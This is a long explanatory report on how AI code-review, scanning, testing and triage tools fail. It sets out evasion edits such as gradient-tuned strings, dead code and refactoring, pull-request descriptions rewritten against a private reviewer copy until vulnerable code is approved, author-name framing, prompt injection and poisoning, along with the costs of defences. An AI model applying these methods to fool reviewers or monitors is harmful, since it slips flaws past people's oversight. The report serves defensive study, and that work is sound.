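# How AI security tools fail: evasion, poisoning and operational failure in code scanning, testing, review and triage

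## What AI security agents do and how they can fail

An AI security agent is a system that uses a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, to perform a software security task. The model takes in and produces text, including program code. Some agents can also use tools to take actions, such as searching a codebase, running a test or changing a file. Organisations use these agents to find and sort vulnerabilities, which are mistakes in a program that let someone do what its owners never intended, such as read another customer's account.

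Automated tools did this work by following fixed rules long before language models existed. A model can also take into account what the code is for, so it can find flaws that no rule describes. But this also means that the wording of a comment or description can change the model's answer, even though it doesn't affect whether a flaw exists.

A hypothetical payments company employs 40 developers, who keep their code in a shared repository. To change the code, a developer opens a pull request, which is a proposed change with a title and description that someone reviews before it is merged into the main copy. A CI/CD pipeline, the automation that builds, checks and releases the software, runs whenever code changes. The company uses AI in four places. An AI reviewer comments on every pull request, and its approval is enough for routine changes, but a person must also approve changes to the payment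 code. A model filters the 1,000 alerts that a static scanner raises each month, 50 of which are real. A testing agent probes a staging server, a private copy of the service used for trying things out. An assistant sorts vulnerability reports from outsiders.

### The four functions

Static application security testing (SAST) looks for flaws in code without running it. A conventional scanner might trace text that a customer types into a web form and raise an alert if it reaches a database command unchecked. Many alerts are false because the check may be somewhere the scanner's rules do not cover. At the payments company, a model reads each alert with the surrounding code and either dismisses it or passes it to a developer, who decides on a fix. Other products use a model during the scan. InfoQ's *Alibaba Open Sources OpenCodeReview for AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026) describes a tool in which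 fixed rules select files and match known patterns while a model analyses the code.

In dynamic application security testing (DAST), an agent probes a running application. It starts with a web address and usually a test account, then sends requests and uses the responses to choose the next request. For example, it may log in as one customer and ask for another customer's invoices. The agent produces a list of findings, ideally each with the request that triggered the fault. The company uses this list to decide what to repair before release. A reproducible finding is good evidence of a fault because the application misbehaved when tested. If the list is empty, that is much weaker evidence that the application has no faults, since the agent may never have reached the faulty page.

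In code review, an AI model assesses a proposed change before anyone merges it. The model receives the changed lines, the title and description, and, in newer products, much of the rest of the repository. It comments on particular lines and sometimes gives an overall verdict, and the team decides whether to merge. Code outside the change can show that a warning is unnecessary. *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an example from GitHub in which an AI reviewer warned that an app could crash when a product was missing. A file outside the change already handled that case, which gave Copilot a reason to drop the warning.

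Triage means deciding which alerts or reports are real, how serious they are and who should act. The model takes in text written by other tools or people, labels each item, estimates its severity and suggests an owner. Those labels determine when, if ever, a security engineer reads the item. The alert filter at the payments company also does triage, on a scanner's output.

### How widely organisations use them

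Adoption is easiest to count for code review, which leaves public traces. By March 2026, Copilot accounted for more than one in five code reviews on GitHub, and more than 12,000 organisations ran it automatically on every pull request, according to GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*. Copilot now also checks proposed changes for secrets, such as passwords, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2026). *When AI Agrees Too Much* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by the company PullFlow that, across tools, one in seven pull requests involved AI review in late 2025. The paper names CodeRabbit and Greptile as popular specialised reviewers, and Anthropic's Claude Code as a general coding agent that teams also use for review.

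In *GitInject*, Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) searched GitHub in September 2026 for workflow files, which tell a pipeline what to run. Roughly 30,300 referred to Claude Code's ready-made action, 2,200 to OpenAI's Codex and 1,600 to Google's Gemini. One organisation can have many such files, so these counts are a better guide to the tools' relative popularity than to the number of companies using them.

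AI now reviews a good deal of code that AI wrote. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) found that Copilot was the reviewer in 21,022 of 47,259 pairings of an AI author with an AI reviewer. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that, in popular repositories, agents were the only reviewers of about 59% of the agent-written pull requests that received any review, though people may have looked without leaving a comment. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that 34% of public repositories with agent-written pull requests merged all of them without review in May 2025, a share that fell to 13% by February 2026.

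### Advisory tools, gates and agents that act

The harm from a wrong answer depends on how the organisation uses the answer. An advisory tool produces comments that a person may ignore. A security gate is a check whose result can block or allow a change. An acting agent holds credentials (passwords or digital keys) and uses them to log in to other systems and take actions there.

Anthropic's Claude Ship, a suite launched in beta in November 2026, contains all of these. According to *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (Pogorelec, 2026), Code Review posts findings on a pull request, Claude Approvals approves changes that the team's policy permits, and PR Steward pushes fixes for failed checks and reviewers' complaints but cannot approve or merge.

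Suppose the payments company's AI reviewer misses a change that lets one customer read another's invoices. If the tool is advisory, a colleague still reads the change and may notice the flaw, although the absence of a warning may make that colleague less careful. If the tool is a gate and its approval suffices, the flaw enters the product without human review. An acting agent can make matters worse, for instance by building further changes on the flawed code. False alarms also do more harm when the tool has more control. An advisory tool's false alarm wastes a few minutes, a gate's can delay an urgent repair, and an acting agent may respond to one by rewriting correct code.

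A single setting can change a product's role. Every Copilot review now includes an assessment of whether the change is ready to approve, which alone does not count toward merging. But administrators can turn on Copilot approvals, which then count toward the number the repository requires, as GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) explains. The option is off by default, and repository administrators can restrict it to certain files.

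Anthropic's documentation for *Claude Approvals* explains that a rule that lets Claude approve changes does not start a code review, so Claude can approve a change that nothing has reviewed. If the policy does not require human approval, a change written by a bot can merge without a person seeing it. Teams can first run the policy in an observe mode, which shows what the outcome would be and normally blocks nothing.

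Agents that can take actions bring the further danger of prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in material the model reads as data and the model follows them. A review agent has to read what strangers submit. In the pipelines that Isbarov and colleagues studied, it also holds a key to the repository, can run commands and can post public comments. They use the developer Simon Willison's term "lethal trifecta" for this combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to send information out. At least one serious attack succeeded against each provider in the configurations they tested.

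### Counting right and wrong answers

Most of the evidence about these tools is based on four counts. Suppose the payments company's filter passes 135 of the month's 1,000 alerts to developers and dismisses the rest, with the following invented results.

| | Alert is real | Alert is false | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model passes it on | 45 (true positives) | 90 (false positives) | 135 |
| Model dismisses it | 5 (false negatives) | 860 (true negatives) | 865 |
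| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

A false positive is a report of a flaw that does not exist, and a false negative is a real flaw that the tool fails to report. Recall is the share of real flaws that the tool reports, here 45 out of 50, or 90%. That figure overstates the scanner's recall, because the table omits real flaws for which the scanner never raised an alert. Precision is the share of reported flaws that are real, here 45 out of 135, or 33%.

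Overall accuracy is a poor guide when real flaws are rare. The filter above classifies 905 of 1,000 alerts correctly, but a filter that dismissed every alert would get 950 right while missing every real flaw. Isbarov and colleagues found the same problem when they tested three simulators that predict whether an attack on an agent will work. Of 69 attack routes, 14 worked on live systems. Two simulators predicted failure every time, so they were correct in 79.7% of cases but detected none of the working attacks. The third detected 4 of the 14 but raised 8 false alarms, which lowered its accuracy to 73.9%.

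Precision also depends on how common flaws are in the material. Alexopoulos and colleagues found that, under neutral instructions, the model Claude Opus 4.5 flagged 95.7% of vulnerable files but also 88% of files of the same kind that developers had already fixed, though some of those flags may have pointed to other, genuine defects. About half the files in that test were vulnerable, so precision was roughly 52%. At the same rates, precision would be about 5% on the payments company's alerts, where one in twenty is real.

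Commercial reviewers achieve better precision by filtering their findings. Pogorelec reports GitHub's own results for three tiers of Copilot review. In the middle tier, 75% of comments pointed to real issues. GitHub estimates that the tiers caught 57%, 61% and 67% of issues, at median costs per review of $0.19, $1.18 and $7.90. Even the most expensive tier therefore missed about a third of issues. These results cover all kinds of bugs, with no separate figure for security flaws. Recall is harder to measure than precision because someone has to know what the tool missed. Partly for that reason, benchmarks such as *ReviewBench* (Zhou and Carderera de Diego, 2026) supply pull requests with a list of the issues to find.

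False positives create more work for people. In a study of networking software by the security company Forescout, also reported by Pogorelec, researchers confirmed 99 of 312 candidate vulnerabilities. The automated analysis took about 10 hours, and the validation took about 80.

### The case for the tools

Finding 99 confirmed vulnerabilities is still worth 90 hours of work, and the growing volume of code changes strengthens the case for using AI. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang et al., 2026) reports that changes to Anthropic's main codebase rose from about 2,500 a day in May to more than 30,000 in September. People cannot read that much code line by line. On the Claude Code team, which keeps a separate repository, unresolved AI findings block a merge, and a risk classifier determines whether a change needs zero, one or two people. Between June and September, merged pull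 requests more than doubled, while the share the team had to undo fell by more than 40%.

That is one team's account of its own product, without a comparison group. The team also relies on automated tests, staged releases and quick rollback. Security poses a more specific problem, because teams undo changes that visibly break something, but a vulnerability can sit in working software for years without breaking anything.

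In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) goes further and argues that agents make routine human inspection unnecessary. He cites research at Microsoft to argue that human review was never very good at finding deep bugs, and notes that it takes 10 to 15% of developers' working time at large organisations. Agents can read the whole codebase, run the tests and propose a repair. He thinks requiring human review of agent-written code only looks safe, because the queue grows until people approve whatever seems plausible. He would reserve human approval for high-risk changes, novel designs and regulated code where a named person must answer for the result.

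The point about rubber-stamping seems right, and anyone who defends human review has to defend the hurried kind that organisations actually get. But the paper presents no new experiment, and other evidence is less favourable. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026)

A study of 278,790 review conversations in 300 open-source projects found that discussions in which people reviewed human-written code led to related changes more often than discussions involving AI agents. Developers may ignore a bot's comment even when it is correct. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, advises teams in its *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* not to treat AI approval as a substitute for human review.

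Much of the disagreement is about whether the errors are accidental or planted by an attacker. For ordinary mistakes in routine code, average performance matters most, and agents may well do better than a tired colleague. An attacker looks for a case in which the reviewer fails and can test attempts in private. Alexopoulos and colleagues got 32 of 33 known vulnerabilities past AI reviewers this way. Monperrus suggests requiring agreement among several independent agents. In GitHub's tests, two models from different providers caught 66.2% of critical bugs, compared with 61.3% for the best single-model setup at the same budget. The gain was real but modest, and the tests did not include attempts to fool the models.

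### Three families of failure

In adversarial manipulation, an attacker shapes the input that a tool processes during use. One form is evasion, which causes the tool to miss a flaw it would otherwise report. Another is prompt injection, which can also make the tool take actions the attacker has chosen.

Poisoning corrupts what a tool learns from, remembers or is built from, so its later results are wrong. The attacker may no longer be active by then, and the code under review may come from an honest employee.

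An operational failure is a harmful error or gap that arises in ordinary use, without an attacker. For example, a scan might stop halfway while the dashboard shows no alerts.

These failures can look identical from outside. If the payments company never receives a warning about the invoice flaw, a misleading description may have swayed the reviewer, a corrupted memory may have caused it to ignore such flaws, or the review may have timed out. Each cause needs a different repair. After manipulation, the company needs to re-examine what that attacker submitted. After poisoning, it has to doubt every result since the corruption began. If the review timed out, the company needs a check that confirms reviews have finished.

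Some attacks can be both prompt injection and poisoning. Many coding agents load instruction files from the repository, and OWASP warns that these files steer every later session. A hostile instruction file in a pull request is prompt injection if the agent obeys it during the review, and it becomes poisoning once somebody merges it.

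## Disguised code that static analysis misses

An attacker can hide a flaw from an AI scanner without giving the model any instructions. The attacker rewrites the code so that its text changes but its behaviour, including the flaw, stays the same. This is called a semantics-preserving edit.

Suppose the payments company's search page puts whatever a customer types straight into a database command, which would let an outsider read other people's records. The AI reviewer flags the flaw, but a dishonest contractor wants to keep it in the code. The contractor could rename a variable everywhere it appears, or insert a string of characters in a comment, which the computer ignores. The contractor could also add a dead branch, which is code behind a condition that is never true, or an inactive block, which the compiler discards unless a particular setting is on. After any of these edits, the customer's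 text still reaches the database unchecked.

A conventional analyser that follows data flow should still raise the alert. It ignores comments and what variable names mean, and a branch that never runs does not break the path from the web form to the database. A language model's verdict depends on patterns learned from other text, so names, comments and dead code can all affect it.

Conventional analysers have other weaknesses. *AdvCodeGen* (Jung, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites recall of only around 50% for rule-based tools on complex code, with false positive rates as high as 63%. Edits that route data through indirect calls or several files can also stop an analyser from tracing it.

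### Tuned strings and Complete Resistance

In *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors*, Sun, Oprea and Wong (2026) measured how often simple edits evade detection. They collected 5,000 vulnerable C and C++ functions and asked six models to label each one vulnerable or benign. They then attacked only the functions a model had correctly labelled vulnerable, and counted an attack as successful when the model changed its answer to benign.

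Each edit carried a string that an algorithm had tuned to push a model towards answering "benign". The algorithm chose replacements using the model's gradients, which show how small changes to the input affect the answer. It tuned each string on ten functions, and the researchers reused the result on all the others. They placed strings in five ways: as a variable's new name, in a comment, in a dead branch, in an inactive preprocessor block, and as the name of an unused macro, a shorthand that the program never calls on. The last two are both preprocessor code, which the compiler handles before translating the program. The strings are mostly gibberish, unlike comments that mislead a model by what they claim. In a comment, a tuned string hid 91.5% of the flaws a model had caught, while random text of the same length hid 13.2%.

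The study's main measure is Complete Resistance, the share of initially detected flaws that a tool still catches under every one of the five edits. Because an attacker needs only one edit that works, this is a better measure of safety than the success rate of any single edit.

Suppose a tool detects 70 flaws and each of five edits hides 14 of them, giving each edit an attack success rate of 20%. If all five hide the same 14 flaws, the tool still detects the other 56 after every edit, and Complete Resistance is 56/70, or 80%. If each edit hides a different 14, together they hide all 70, and Complete Resistance is zero. Real results fall in between. With GPT-5-mini, no single edit hid more than 28% of the flaws, but the five together hid 44%.

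The two figures in the paper's abstract, a Complete Resistance of 0.12% and "over 87%" of detected flaws hidden by edits, describe different models, as the detailed results show. The 0.12% belongs to CodeAstra, a model specialised in finding vulnerabilities, when the researchers tuned the strings on CodeAstra itself. It had caught 3,454 flaws and still caught only 4 of them under every one of the five edits, which means the edits hid 99.88%. The 87% is the edits' lowest combined success rate among the five weakest of the six models.

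| Model | Flaws caught before the edits | Complete Resistance to borrowed strings | Complete Resistance to strings tuned on the model itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | 31.04% | 0.32% | 0.13% |
| CodeAstra | 69.08% | 5.00% | 0.12% |
| StarCoder2-15B | 99.04% | 12.28% | 9.61% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 22.42% | 0.62% | not tested |
| GPT-4o | 46.00% | 13.00% | not tested |
| GPT-5-mini | 73.62% | 55.96% | not tested |

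The borrowed strings came from Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, a fairly small model that anyone can download. An attacker can use such strings against commercial models, whose makers do not publish the internals that tuning requires. Tuning the string on the target itself is more effective. Renaming hid 27% of the flaws that Qwen2.5-Coder-32B had caught when the string came from the smaller model, and 93% when the researchers tuned it on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. That tuning took about 20 hours on one high-end graphics processor.

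The results come from older models that saw one function at a time. GPT-5-mini flagged 54% of harmless functions and CodeAstra flagged 70%, so neither would make a good security gate even without an attacker. The researchers checked that the edited code still parsed, and they compiled a subset of it, but they did not run it.

### Attacks that need only the verdict

Tuning a string requires access to the internals of at least one model. *Shield broken* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents SVulAttack, a tool that uses only the label a detector returns, which is roughly what an outsider sees when a gate accepts or rejects a change. SVulAttack uses a similarity measure to estimate which statements matter most to the verdict and how confident the model is, then searches for a combination of edits that changes the label. One version takes the best available step each time, and the other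 uses a genetic algorithm, which combines and mutates promising candidates.

They tested it on four open models (LineVul, StagedVulBERT, Code Llama and Deepseek-Coder) and four commercial ones (GPT-5 nano, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4). Against LineVul, the genetic version succeeded 49.0% of the time, two and a half times the rate of DIP, an earlier label-only attack. LineVul is much smaller than the commercial models, so that figure is a poor guide to the attack's success rate against them.

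Attacks that combine several kinds of edit tend to do better. *HogVul* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) coordinated edits at two levels and improved on earlier attacks by 26.05% on average. Jung and colleagues had a language model write the edits, following 19 rules such as replacing one kind of loop with another or nesting code more deeply. Their best success rate was 81.5%, against a small version of StarCoder2 trained for the task. But only 91.88% of their rewrites passed unit tests, which are small automated checks of a program's behaviour, so some rewrites changed what the code did. An experiment that does not check for this may count a flaw as hidden when the edit has removed it.

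### Small bugs in familiar code

A model trained on thousands of copies of a common function may overlook a small change in the next copy. *Trust Me, I Know This Function* (Bernstein, Beste and colleagues, 2025) shows how an attacker can exploit this error. In one example, a function that checks whether a letter is a vowel has lower-case "u" missing from its list, but models still treated "u" as a vowel. The attacker makes a later decision depend on the altered function, so the program takes one path when it runs and the model predicts the other. At the payments company, a model might infer that the search page always cleans the customer's text when the cleaning step never runs.

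The main experiment tested whether models could predict a program's output, which is a different task from finding vulnerabilities. The researchers combined 50 short Python programs with ten altered functions and ran each combination ten times. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 90.8% to 8.9%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 84.3% to 17.1%, and Gemini 2.0 Flash's from 92.2% to 24.1%. All ten functions came from a search that used only GPT-4o, so the attack transferred to the other two models. Adding the same functions without the bug lowered accuracy only slightly, so the extra code was not the main cause of the drop. A detailed warning with an example of the trick did not change average accuracy, which stayed at 16.7%.

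Models that reason at length before answering did much better. GPT-o3, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised most of the altered functions, but one of the alterations still cut their average accuracy from 100% to 13%.

### Agents that read whole repositories

Two studies from late 2026 tested current agents on full codebases. Both propose that software makers use edits that disguise code to slow down attackers looking for flaws. The same edits could hide a flaw from a company's own reviewer.

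In *Hardening JavaScript Programs against LLM-Based Vulnerability Detection*, Tian, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on 40 real applications averaging 37,000 lines. The agents could search files and run code. Each application had a known vulnerability that became public only after the agents' underlying models were released, so the models could not have memorised it. The researchers tried an adapted version of the familiar-pattern attack and their own system, AntiAgent, which makes many edits to programs with known flaws, records how an agent investigates each version, and turns the edits that mislead the agent into reusable rules.

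| Agent and model | Recall on original code | Recall after familiar-pattern edits | Recall after AntiAgent's edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-6.1-sol | 62.5% | 57.5% | 30.0% |
| Claude Code, Opus 5.5 | 100.0% | 77.5% | 45.0% |
| ZCode, GLM-5.3 | 70.0% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| OpenAnt, GPT-6.1-sol | 87.5% | 42.5% | 35.0% |

The older tricks now work much less well against the three general coding agents. Renaming alone lowered Codex's recall only to 55.0%. The familiar-pattern column also overstates the effect of those edits, because they broke 7 of the 40 flaws, so up to 7 of the 9 that Claude Code missed may no longer have existed. AntiAgent's edits left all 40 flaws exploitable, and the applications still passed all 10,062 of their tests.

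The ability to run code did not protect the agents, because it helps only when an agent runs the right test. In one case, a widely used library did not limit the length of a text input, so a long input could make it extremely slow. On the original code, Codex tried such an input and saw the slowdown. AntiAgent's version appeared to clean the input but passed the original on unchanged. Codex concluded that the input was safe, and a local check seemed to confirm this.

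AntiAgent could modify the whole program, and it increased the programs' size by 37% on average. The contractor with a single pull request can change far less code, and a colleague may ask why the change includes code that does nothing. Someone who publishes a malicious package doesn't have these limits. Applying the finished rules cost an average of $1.94 per program.

Ordinary refactoring can make vulnerabilities harder for AI agents to find and trigger. Zhu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis*, collected common refactoring habits, such as moving repeated steps into a shared function, from about 2,000 real code changes. They applied 21 of these to C and C++ projects and asked agents to find a flaw and build an input that triggers it. Across nine pairings of a model with agent software, average success fell from 32.8%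 to 19.1%, and Claude Mythos 5.2 lost more than half of its successes. Textbook edits, such as renaming and adding dead code, lowered the average only to 26.9%.

Agents in that study were instructed to read the source and not to build or run the project, so it probably understates what an agent with a working test environment can do. The samples were also small, with at most 18 codebases per edit. Still, the effect appeared without any attacker in two successive versions of Mongoose, a networking library. The only difference between them was that two function calls had ended up in separate files, yet the agent found the flaw in one version and missed it in the other.

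It is hard to predict whether disguising code will help or hurt detection by a particular tool. *Robustness and Trade-offs for Code LLMs on Protected Code* (2026) cites evidence that it sometimes improves detection. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) found that models can rank differently for robustness when they run inside different agent software. Results for a model may therefore not carry over to a product built on it, so a company has to test the product it uses.

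### Defences and their costs

The simplest defence that Sun and colleagues tried deletes comments and preprocessor lines before the model reads the code. It stopped the three attacks that rely on those lines, but not attacks that use renaming or dead branches. It also changed verdicts on code that nobody had attacked. Llama3.1-8B caught 8.6% more flaws, but its false positive rate rose from 16.8% to 18.0%. The researchers count these changed verdicts against the defence, though for that model it looks like a reasonable trade. A greater risk is that preprocessor lines can determine which code the compiler includes, so a tool that deletes them may analyse a different program from the one that will run.

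One defense gives the model five randomly renamed copies of each function and takes a majority vote. It requires five model calls per function and lowered the success of renaming attacks only from 43.5% to 34.6% on Llama3.1-8B and from 85.4% to 82.7% on CodeAstra.

Retraining Llama3.1-8B on attacked examples almost eliminated the comment attack, but newly tuned renaming strings then succeeded 89.6% of the time, up from 43.5%. Complete Resistance rose from 0.13% to 3.88%. The retrained model also caught fewer of the flaws in unedited code, 24.7% compared with 31.0% before.

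Warning current agents that code might be disguised helps somewhat. When Tian and colleagues warned Codex, its recall rose from 30.0% to 37.5%. Describing the kinds of edit and removing comments and dead code first raised it to 42.5%, still well below the 62.5% on the original code. Disguising the code also made it more expensive to check, raising Claude Code's bill for the 40 applications from $34 to $82.

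A larger budget also helps only up to a point. Zhu and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex, four times the usual budget, and its success rate on refactored code levelled off at about 42%, compared with 63% on the original code. They also told the agent which edit they had used and let it rewrite the code before looking for the flaw. This recovered 25.9 percentage points of the success rate for textbook edits but only 3.5 for ordinary refactoring.

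Running a conventional analyser alongside the model is an easy precaution against the simple edits, although Sun and colleagues did not study such combinations. The protection can be lost if the model filters the analyser's alerts. At the payments company, the scanner would still raise an alert about the search page after the contractor's renaming, but the model could then dismiss it. To keep the protection, the company would have to send a person any alert in which the scanner has traced customer input to a database command, however the model classifies it.

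## Misleading comments and descriptions in code review

The dishonest contractor at the payments company could also leave the code as it is and change the text around it. A pull request contains text that has no effect on how the program runs: code comments, a title and description, commit messages that summarise each saved change, and the author's name. If the contractor writes a long explanation in the description of why the search page is safe, an AI reviewer may approve the change, even though customers' text still goes straight into the database command.

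People judge the same facts differently depending on how someone presents them, which psychologists call the framing effect. Review tools make models prone to this effect by mixing contributors' claims about the code with the code itself. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (Shahriar, Cai and colleagues, 2026) points out that the open-source reviewer PR-Agent puts the contributor's pull request title, branch name and description in the same message as the code.

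Reviewers still need comments and descriptions, because code often doesn't show what its author meant it to do, and a reviewer who knows the purpose can notice when the code doesn't match it. Alexopoulos and colleagues saw this with a change that reintroduced a weakness in a Python toolkit. Claude Code approved the change when its description was bland. When the researchers added a claim that the change introduced a protection, Claude Code reported that the code removed that protection and rejected the change.

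### Fixed comments on short programs

*LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think* (Thornton, 2026) tested whether deceptive comments hide flaws from LLM reviewers. Thornton wrote 100 short programs in Python, JavaScript and Java, each with one known vulnerability, and prepared up to eight versions of each that differed only in their comments. Some versions had no comments, some had accurate ones, and some had false ones, such as a claim that a security team had already approved the code. Eight models available in February 2026 reviewed the programs in 9,366 trials.

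Deceptive comments made little difference to how many flaws the models found. Claude Opus 4.6 found 95% of the flaws in programs without comments and 94% in the same programs with deceptive ones. GPT-5.2 found 93.0% and 91.9%. Perplexity's Sonar Pro had the largest fall, 4.1 percentage points, and three models did slightly better with the deceptive comments. None of the differences was statistically significant. Thornton also tried three kinds of more elaborate deceptive comment on 30 of the programs, and they worked no better.

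The central comparison uses at most 100 programs per model, each reviewed once, so the result is less firm than the total of 9,366 trials suggests. That total covers every kind of comment and three sets of instructions. Thornton calculates that even five newly missed flaws and no newly found ones would not reach the usual threshold for statistical significance. The study therefore rules out a large effect but could have missed a small one. The direction of the changes still supports Thornton's reading. Across the five commercial models, the reviewers missed 14 flaws only when the deceptive comments were present and found 13 only when the comments were present, about what chance would produce.

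### Descriptions refined against a private copy

Alexopoulos and colleagues also found that fixed wording did little to mislead AI reviewers. They chose 20 real projects that use Claude Code or CodeRabbit, took 33 vulnerabilities that the projects had already fixed, and prepared pull requests that undid the fixes. When the descriptions were bland, Claude Code rejected 16 of 17 pull requests and CodeRabbit rejected 13 of 16. The researchers then added various combinations of claims, such as an appeal to the author's expertise. In 264 tests, these claims led to only one extra approval, and CodeRabbit rejected that same change in all five repeat reviews. Some claims made the reviewers more suspicious.

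In the attack that worked, a language model wrote a description of the change, and the researchers submitted it to a private copy of the project that used the same reviewer. If the reviewer rejected the change, the model rewrote the description to answer the objections, and the researchers resubmitted it. First drafts passed in 15 of the 33 cases. With up to ten revisions allowed, all 17 changes passed Claude Code, none needing more than four, and 15 of 16 passed CodeRabbit. One successful description contained a formal-looking but false proof of safety, and the reviewer gave the change full marks for security.

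Each round cost less than $2. The real project's maintainers would see only the final version, not the failed attempts.

The 32 successes include four changes that the reviewers had approved even with a bland description, three of them because of a bug in CodeRabbit. Without those four, the attack got 28 of 29 changes past reviewers that had initially caught them. In repeated reviews, Claude Code approved the same text only 76% of the time and CodeRabbit 66%, but an attacker needs just one approval.

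Repeated attempts alone don't explain the success. When the researchers resubmitted the rejected bland versions ten times each, Claude Code approved them in only 4% of reviews and CodeRabbit in 8%. For the 17 cases in which a first draft had failed but refinement had worked, the researchers also generated ten new descriptions each without using the reviewer's objections. At least one description passed in only 7 of those cases.

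In the one case that never passed, the change used a function that runs text as code. CodeRabbit flagged that function every time, regardless of the description. Other CodeRabbit checks were easier to defeat because they searched for a piece of text without distinguishing comments from working code.

Comments alone can also mislead detectors when an attacker adapts them. In *ALIBI*, Wu and Nita-Rotaru (2026) report success rates above 90% against four detectors built on small or older models. They found that filtering out unverifiable comments was a far better defense than warning the model.

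### Why the results differ

Both main studies found that false claims achieve little when the attacker doesn't revise them, so the studies disagree less than their titles suggest. Thornton explicitly left out attackers who revise their comments in response to a particular reviewer. The reassuring result therefore applies to an attacker who gets one attempt. An outsider can often get more attempts by installing the same commercial reviewer on a private copy of a public project. The payments company's contractor may not need a copy, because the company's own reviewer gives feedback on every draft.

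Thornton's programs were also much smaller than a real repository. They were mostly 15 to 60 lines long, and each fitted in a single file, so a model could usually check a comment against all the relevant code. In a real repository, someone can claim in a description that a distant part of the system handles the danger, which takes much more work to check.

Model strength explains little of the gap. The review pipelines that Alexopoulos and colleagues attacked used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, both from late 2025. Thornton tested a slightly newer Claude model, but also tested DeepSeek-Coder-V2, a much weaker model that found only 53% of the flaws in uncommented code. Fixed comments didn't reliably mislead that model either.

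The studies also scored their results differently. Thornton counted a flaw as found if the model's answer contained a keyword for it. A deceptive comment may name the flaw it denies, so a model could get credit for a detection just by repeating the comment. Thornton checked 14 answers to the more elaborate comments and found one case of this, but the sample is too small to show how common such cases are. In the other study, two researchers read each review and classed it as an approval, a rejection or unclear, which is closer to what decides whether code gets merged.

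A bigger gap in Thornton's test is that all 100 programs are vulnerable. Thornton acknowledges that the study didn't measure false positives. A model that listed every common flaw for every program would have scored close to 100%, with or without deceptive comments.

### High detection rates on vulnerable code

The first experiment by Alexopoulos and colleagues shows why tests of vulnerability detection need to include clean code. They gave six models 247 vulnerable files and 250 files that developers had fixed, and asked about each in neutral terms. Claude Opus 4.5 flagged 95.7% of the vulnerable files, which is level with the best models in Thornton's test, but it also flagged 88% of the fixed ones. The gap was only 7.7 percentage points, so a developer could learn almost nothing from a flag about whether the known vulnerability was present.

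The researchers checked a sample of Opus's flags on fixed files by hand and found that 57.5% pointed to other real defects, which developers later repaired. If that sample is typical, Opus raised false alarms on about 37% of the fixed files. The researchers also checked its flags on the vulnerable files and found that only 54% identified the vulnerability that the developers had fixed, so Opus found the known flaw in about 52% of those files.

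When the models were told that the code was free of the vulnerability in question, GPT-4o-mini's detection rate fell from 97.2% to 3.6%, Sonnet 4.5's from 97.4% to 75.5%, and Opus 4.5's from 95.7% to 88.8%. This claim was part of the task instructions, which an outside contributor doesn't normally control.

For the two Claude models, even this decline may not be a real loss. Among Sonnet's flags on vulnerable files, the share that named the right flaw rose from 42.4% under neutral wording to 58.5% under the reassuring wording. Multiplying that share by the rate at which Sonnet flagged vulnerable files shows that it found the known flaw in about 41% of them under neutral wording and 44% under the reassuring wording. The flags it stopped raising were mostly ones that named the wrong flaw. The same calculation for Opus gives 52% and 55%.

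### Author names and the wording of the task

Shahriar and colleagues tested the kind of context that review tools receive every day. They gave eight models 435 vulnerable C and C++ functions and 435 fixed counterparts, and changed only the code's supposed author, the description of the task, or whether an earlier check had passed. The commercial models were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which they used between late 2025 and early 2026.

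The supposed author's reputation had a large effect on the open models. Llama 3.3 caught 17.6 percentage points more flaws when the supposed author was a new junior developer than when it was a senior security engineer. The difference for each commercial model was under five points, and GPT-5.2 and Claude caught slightly fewer flaws when the code was attributed to the junior developer. Claude's overall difference was 0.7 points, but its results varied more on individual flaws, as it caught 12 only in the junior's version and 15 only in the senior's.

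The description of the task mattered more and affected every model in the same direction. The researchers compared a reminder that false alarms delay development with a reminder that missed flaws can lead to a breach. Recall was lower with the first reminder, by 21.5 points for GPT-5.2, 19.9 for Gemini and 13.6 for Claude. This can happen without an attacker. If the payments company grew tired of false alarms and added such a reminder to its reviewer's instructions, it could lose real findings along with the false alarms.

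When a change of context raised or lowered recall, the false positive rate moved in the same direction by about as many percentage points, on average. Half the functions in the test were vulnerable, so the models' precision of 49% to 55% was hardly better than guessing. The context changed how readily the models raised an alarm but did little to help them tell vulnerable code from safe code. A test must include safe code to distinguish these two effects.

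Subtle flaws were easier to hide. Changing the supposed author shifted recall by an average of 17 points for flaws that a reviewer can find only by working out how the program behaves, such as a possible division by zero, compared with 8.6 points for flaws with a recognisable pattern. This may be another reason Thornton's comments had so little effect, since the commercial models found about nine in ten of those flaws without help.

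Shahriar and colleagues also combined a respected author's name, a reassuring remark and a list of passed checks into one fixed attack. With it, Llama 3.3 missed 97% of the flaws it had caught before, Gemini 45%, GPT-5.2 33% and Claude 16%. Fixed text can therefore be harmful, but the models in this test were given single functions, could not look up anything else and had to explain their verdict in ten words or fewer. The reviewers that resisted fixed claims in the study by Alexopoulos and colleagues could search the whole project for evidence. The success rate also counts only flaws that went from caught to missed, so it includes some verdicts that might have changed on a second reading even without the attack.

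### Attempts on real systems and tests of newer reviewers

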